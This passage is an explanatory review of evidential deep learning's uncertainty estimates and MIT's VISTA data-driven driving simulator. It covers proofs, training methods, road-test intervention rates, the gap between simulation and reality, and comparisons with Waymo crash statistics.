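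Shen and colleagues also found errors in the proofs of two theorems by Bengs and colleagues. One theorem fails once the error is corrected. Shen and colleagues proved a stronger version of the other, which shows that epistemic uncertainty never vanishes for this class of methods, whatever the coefficient.

This theorem is not evidence against deep evidential regression, because Shen and colleagues say in an appendix that Amini's objective "cannot be subsumed by our work". For his loss, they point to Meinert and colleagues' analysis. The theorem does cover two other evidential methods for regression.

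Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, come closer to Amini's case. They prove that the best fit for his type of loss is not unique when there is no penalty, which is the ambiguity in the table. They also propose judging estimates of epistemic uncertainty against how much an ordinary network's predictions vary when it is trained on many freshly drawn data sets. In a two-class simulation with 100 such data sets, the evidential estimates differed substantially from this standard with or without a penalty, but the penalty they tested was not the one in Amini's loss.

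### Where a relative warning is enough

An epistemic score can still be useful if it is used only to send doubtful cases to a person. Meinert and colleagues concede that the score's exact size matters less in that case, and that heuristics such as deep evidential regression are "still highly valuable" because they need no unfamiliar examples in training. Jürgens and colleagues also note that spotting unfamiliar inputs requires only a ranking, which probably explains why evidential methods do well at it.

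This defence is convincing only for uses that depend on the ranking of the epistemic scores rather than their size. If every score were ten times too large, the 100 most doubtful images would still be the same 100, but a car that chose its braking distance from an epistemic error in metres would brake far too early. Even the ranking needs testing on the kinds of unfamiliar input that matter, since the method doesn't guarantee that it is right.

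For screening molecules, ranking them by uncertainty may be enough. Soleimany, Amini, Rus and others applied evidential deep learning to predicting molecular properties in 2021. *Uncertainty Quantification and Propagation in Atomistic Machine Learning* (Dai, Adhikari and Wen, 2024) describes how researchers use uncertainty to choose new atomic structures, add them to the training data and retrain the model. If a laboratory can analyse only 50 of 10,000 candidates and picks the most uncertain ones, doubling every uncertainty score doesn't change its choice. But chemists also feed predicted forces and reaction rates into further simulations, and they need the actual size of the uncertainty to carry it through to the final result.

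When the size of the uncertainty estimate matters, one option is to use an ensemble, but only during training. Shen and colleagues trained 100 classifiers, each on a random 80% of the data, and then trained one evidential network to reproduce the spread of their answers. The finished network needs only a single run, and its epistemic uncertainty shrinks as the training set grows. Across four tests of spotting unfamiliar images, its average AUC was about 0.95, against 0.94 for the best of the older evidential methods. The gain was larger on a harder image collection. The method requires training 100 extra networks, but a car's computer would not have to run them.

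Researchers have also extended evidential learning to language models. *When to Say “I’m Not Sure”* (2025), a research summary from the Munich Center for Machine Learning, describes a method called IB-EDL, which filters out irrelevant information inside the model and penalises confidence that rests on it. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning (further training for a particular task), IB-EDL reduced overconfidence by about 70% without lowering accuracy. For a model with 90% confidence that was right 70% of the time, this would shrink the gap from 20 percentage points to 6.

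The researchers tested Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral-7B, all well behind current models, on common-sense reasoning and reading comprehension. These tasks resemble classification, so the results don't test Amini's regression loss. Much of what people use language models for involves open-ended text, where MCML says measuring uncertainty remains "tricky".

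## VISTA: learning to steer in a simulator made from real drives

VISTA adds some unfamiliar situations to the training data, whereas evidential regression aims to warn users about unfamiliar inputs. Imitation learning trains a controller to copy recorded human steering. Careful drivers rarely leave their lane, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover after a small mistake takes the car off-centre. Collecting such examples on real roads would mean nearly crashing many times.

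Practising in a simulator is safer, but many driving simulators resemble video games, and networks trained on their images often fail on real ones. In *Learning Robust Control Policies for End-to-End Autonomous Driving From Data-Driven Simulation*, Amini, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2020) found that networks trained only in CARLA, a widely used simulator of this kind, could not drive on real roads. Their own simulator, VISTA (Virtual Image Synthesis and Transformation for Autonomy), makes its images from recordings of real drives.

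### One step of the simulation

A person first drives along a road with a camera running. VISTA then places a virtual car on that road, and the network in training steers it. At each step the network receives an image and chooses a curvature $\kappa$, which is 1 divided by the turning radius. If the car moves at speed $v$ for a time $\Delta t$, its heading changes by $\Delta\theta$, and it moves sideways by $\Delta x$ and forwards by $\Delta y$:

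$$\Delta\theta = v\,\Delta t\,\kappa, \qquad \Delta x = \frac{1-\cos\Delta\theta}{\kappa}, \qquad \Delta y = \frac{\sin\Delta\theta}{\kappa}.$$

At 20 km/h, a car steering with a curvature of 0.02 per metre (a turning radius of 50 metres) turns about 6° and moves 31 cm sideways in one second. If the road is straight and the network doesn't correct its steering, the car is a metre off-centre after about 1.8 seconds.

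VISTA next finds the recorded frame taken closest to the car's new position. A second network estimates the distance to every point in that frame, so the program can place the pixels in three-dimensional space and project them back into an image from the virtual car's viewpoint. The new image covers a narrower angle than the original 120°, which leaves the car some room to turn without its view extending past the edge of the recording. The program fills any remaining gaps by interpolation and passes the image to the driving network for the next step.

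The method works up to about 15° and 1.5 metres from the recorded drive. A car usually has less than a metre of free space within its lane, so this range includes positions outside the lane. VISTA can cover thousands of kilometres of road with several hundred gigabytes of video, without a three-dimensional model of a whole city.

### Training without human steering

The 2020 version uses reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error from rewards. It receives a reward of 1 for every step until the car is more than a metre from the recorded path, which ends the attempt. Each steering choice is then scored by the rewards that follow it:

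$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount $\gamma$ gives later rewards less weight. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, a choice with three rewards left before the attempt ends scores $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71$, while one followed by a long stretch of good driving scores nearly 10. Training makes higher-scoring choices more likely. The network is never given the human's steering, although the human's path still defines the centre of the lane.

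Training stopped once the network could drive 10 km in simulation without leaving its lane, which took 1.5 million iterations on average. (MIT News' *System trains driverless cars in simulation before they hit the road* gives the distance as 10,000 km.) Networks learned faster from daytime recordings than night-time ones, and faster on highways than rural roads. Rain made little difference, which surprised the researchers.

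### The 2020 road test

The team then installed the networks in a Toyota Prius and tested them on more than 3 km of rural road that was not in the training data. The road had plants growing through its cracks, strong shadows from trees, and no clear lane markings. The car kept to 20 km/h while the network steered, and a safety driver intervened whenever the car left its lane.

For comparison, the researchers trained nearly identical networks in three other ways. The first network learned to copy human steering from real recordings, with off-centre views added to teach it to recover. The other two learned from CARLA's steering labels. One used domain randomisation, in which the team varied CARLA's weather, sunlight and colours so that the real world might look like one more variation. The other used domain adaptation, in which the network also trained on real images without steering labels.

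They trained each type of network three times and tested every copy on the whole track. The VISTA networks needed no interventions in more than 10 km. Domain adaptation needed one every 700 metres, and domain randomisation one every 220 metres. Imitation did better than both, but not as well as VISTA. These rates depend heavily on the road and the set-up. *Learning to Drive from Simulation without Real World Labels* (2018), the original paper on the domain-adaptation method, reports 3 km between interventions on its own lane-following task.

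The researchers also started the car off-centre or at an angle at 15 places on the track. They counted a trial as a success if the car returned to the centre of its lane within five seconds. The VISTA networks recovered more than twice as often as the imitation network, which came second. Amini told MIT News that other leading controllers "all tragically failed at that", which overstates the result because the imitation network recovered in some trials.

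### LiDAR, event cameras and a better-informed teacher

*VISTA 2.0* (Amini, Wang and colleagues, 2021), presented at a conference in 2022, added two sensors. One, LiDAR, measures distances with laser beams and returns a cloud of points. If the simulator only shifted this cloud to a new viewpoint, the result would include points that should now be hidden, and the ring pattern the beams produce would break up. VISTA 2.0 therefore removes the hidden points, fills in the surfaces between the rest, and samples those surfaces along the paths the beams would take from the new position.

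An event camera detects changes in brightness at each pixel, more than 10,000 times a second, instead of taking whole pictures. VISTA 2.0 simulates one by generating extra frames between the recorded frames and registering an event wherever the brightness changes enough.

The training method also changed. A simple steering program with access to the car's true position in the simulator works out how to return to the lane from random starting points. The network learns to give the same commands from the sensor data alone. The researchers compared this with imitation learning from about three hours of real driving. The error and crash columns in the table give daytime results. Recovery is the share of attempts in which the car recovered after starting up to 2 metres off-centre or turned by up to 30°.

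| Sensor | Training | Open-loop error (×10⁻⁵) | Crash rate in simulation | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Imitation | 0.64 | 8.0% | 0.27 |
| Camera | VISTA | 3.01 | 0.2% | 0.90 |
| LiDAR | Imitation | 0.92 | 66.4% | 0.16 |
| LiDAR | VISTA | 7.35 | 33.4% | 0.83 |
| Event camera | Imitation | 0.18 | 48.6% | 0.00 |
| Event camera | VISTA | 20.75 | 16.6% | 0.90 |

The VISTA-trained networks recovered much more often than the imitation networks, but the imitation networks seem to have been trained without the added off-centre views that the 2020 version had, which would make them easier to beat. The crash rates were measured in VISTA itself, where the VISTA-trained networks had been trained. Road trials totalling 45 km also favoured VISTA training, though the VISTA-trained event-camera network still needed far more interventions than the VISTA-trained camera and LiDAR networks.

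### Why the network with the lower error crashed more

An open-loop test compares a network's steering with a human's on recorded images. In a closed-loop test, the network's steering determines its next input. Imitation learning had the lower open-loop error in 17 of the 18 combinations of sensor and driving conditions the team tested, but the higher crash rate in all 18.

The camera network trained by imitation had a typical daytime error in curvature of about 0.0025 per metre, which is small compared with ordinary bends of up to 0.05. But a constant error of that size on a straight road would put the car 2 metres off course after 40 metres, which counts as a crash in these simulations. An open-loop test can't reveal this drift, because each new image comes from the human's drive, with the car back in the centre of the lane. A network that steers back towards the centre is safer than one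 that makes smaller errors but can't recover from them.

Event cameras create another problem because the motion they detect shows how the car is already turning. A network can therefore predict the human's steering accurately without learning where the road is. To prevent this, the researchers sometimes made the simulated car take a random step, so that its motion no longer indicated the right command. On the road, this reduced the average number of interventions from 18 to 6.5, compared with 28 for imitation learning.

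*Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern at comma.ai, which makes driver-assistance software. The imitation network had the lowest open-loop error but passed only 5 of 24 lane-centring tests in a separate simulator. A network trained in a simulator that re-renders recorded images, much as VISTA does, passed all 24. This is stronger evidence than VISTA's own simulated crash rates, because neither network had trained in the test simulator. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) also reports almost no correlation between older open-loop scores and closed-loop ones.

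### Adding other vehicles

The 2020 simulator could re-render the traffic in a recording, but that traffic couldn't react to the virtual car. If the virtual car swerved towards another vehicle, that vehicle would continue as it had in the recording.

In *Learning Interactive Driving Policies via Data-driven Simulation*, Wang, Amini and colleagues (2021) added computer-generated cars to the recorded scenes and used reinforcement learning to train networks to follow or overtake them. In 63 trials with a real car at about 15 km/h, the network had to get past one other car. The safety driver intervened in none of the 33 trials with a stationary car and 3 of the 30 with a moving one. With so few trials, the true intervention rate for moving cars could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 27%.

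All three interventions happened while the car was overtaking from the right. The researchers suspect that the camera had shifted slightly since calibration. A 1° error makes an object 5 metres away appear about 9 cm out of place. In one of these trials, the car cut back in too early after the other vehicle had left the camera's view. The team suggested adding side cameras.

Gordon's (2022) MIT article, *Researchers release open-source photorealistic simulator for autonomous driving*, says that cars trained in VISTA 2.0 could handle the "elusive tail of challenging failures". The published road tests support a much narrower claim, as they cover only lane-keeping, recovery from off-centre starts and encounters with one other car at low speed.

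Re-rendering also has limits that more training won't remove. Goff and colleagues list errors in estimated distance, areas hidden from the original camera, and headlights and reflections that look wrong from a new angle. These flaws grow as the virtual car moves away from the recorded path, so a network can learn to infer its position from them instead of from the road. To counter this, the team limited how much information the network could take from each image. They also trained a second network in a world model, which generates each new image instead of re-rendering a recorded one. This network passed all 24 lane-centring tests and 19 of 20 lane-change tests, while the network trained with re-rendering passed all 20 lane-change tests. Both networks then steered cars for 500 users over about two months, with drivers ready to take over.

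### Checking a simulator against the road

A simulator can hide failures that would happen on the road or produce failures that wouldn't. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) reviewed 235 studies of this problem in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*. They conclude that building a simulator from real data alone doesn't show that a car will behave the same way on the road as it does in the simulator. Only 61 of the studies used more than one type of measure, such as sensor accuracy together with driving behaviour.

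The most direct check of a simulator is to run the same controller in it and on a real road. *Cam2Sim* (2026) tested a driving network three times on a real route, three times in an ordinary simulator and three times in a simulator with images reconstructed from recordings. The network's paths were closer to the real ones with the reconstructed images than in the ordinary simulator, but three runs of each are only preliminary evidence.

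*Sim2Val* (2025) took bends, junctions and stops from road tests, replayed two seconds of each, and let the network drive the next eight in simulation. Measures such as distance from the lane centre correlated highly with those from the real car. Developers can use such a correlation to make more precise estimates from a limited number of road tests. With a correlation of 0.9 and unlimited simulation, the variance of an estimate falls to $1 - 0.9^2 = 19\%$ of its original value, so 100 road events are as informative as about 530 would be without simulation. However, a correlation measured on ordinary bends may not hold in a near-crash.

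Other checks are less direct. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* reports that its scores, which use synthetic views prepared in advance, correlate strongly with closed-loop results, but those results come from another simulator. *Dash2Sim* (2026) replayed drives reconstructed from dashcam videos, and 2,201 scenes scored above 90. This shows that the reconstructed paths, objects and maps are consistent with one another, but it doesn't show how a new controller would perform on those roads.

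The evidence for VISTA is that networks trained in it outperformed networks trained by imitation, both in simulation and on the road. But the event-camera network trained in VISTA strayed further from the lane centre on the road than the imitation network did, although it had strayed less in five of the six simulated conditions.

### How much safety evidence 10 km provides

If interventions occur independently at a constant rate of $r$ per kilometre, the chance of seeing none in 10 km is $e^{-10r}$. This falls to 5% at $r = 0.3$, so the 2020 result rules out, at 95% confidence, only rates above about one intervention every 3.3 km. That is enough to show that VISTA did better than domain adaptation, which at one intervention every 700 metres would have needed about 14 in 10 km. Ruling out a rate of one per 1,000 km with the same confidence would take about 3,000 km without an intervention.

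The independence assumption also favours VISTA, because its three networks drove the same roads. If only the 3 km of distinct road counts as evidence about other roads, the limit rises to about one intervention per kilometre. The result applies only to steering at a fixed 20 km/h, by networks trained without simulated traffic.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, roughly 40 million times the distance of the 2020 test. It reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% below the estimated 3.77 for human drivers on similar streets. Waymo's rate is based on about 180 crashes, enough to estimate it to within about 15%. The figures are Waymo's own, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found a lower crash rate than for human drivers, with 64 crashes serious enough for a police report in about 50 million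 driverless miles (*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*).

The Waymo and MIT results can't be compared as rates because they measure different outcomes. Waymo counts injury crashes regardless of fault, while the MIT team counted takeovers by a safety driver, most of which would probably not have led to an injury. Waymo's record is much larger, but its comparison excludes freeways, and MIT researcher Bryan Reimer points out that the software kept changing as the miles accumulated (quoted in Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

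In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after three of them entered an active construction closure and another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt and nothing was hit, so the incidents would not count as injury crashes, but a safety driver would probably have intervened.
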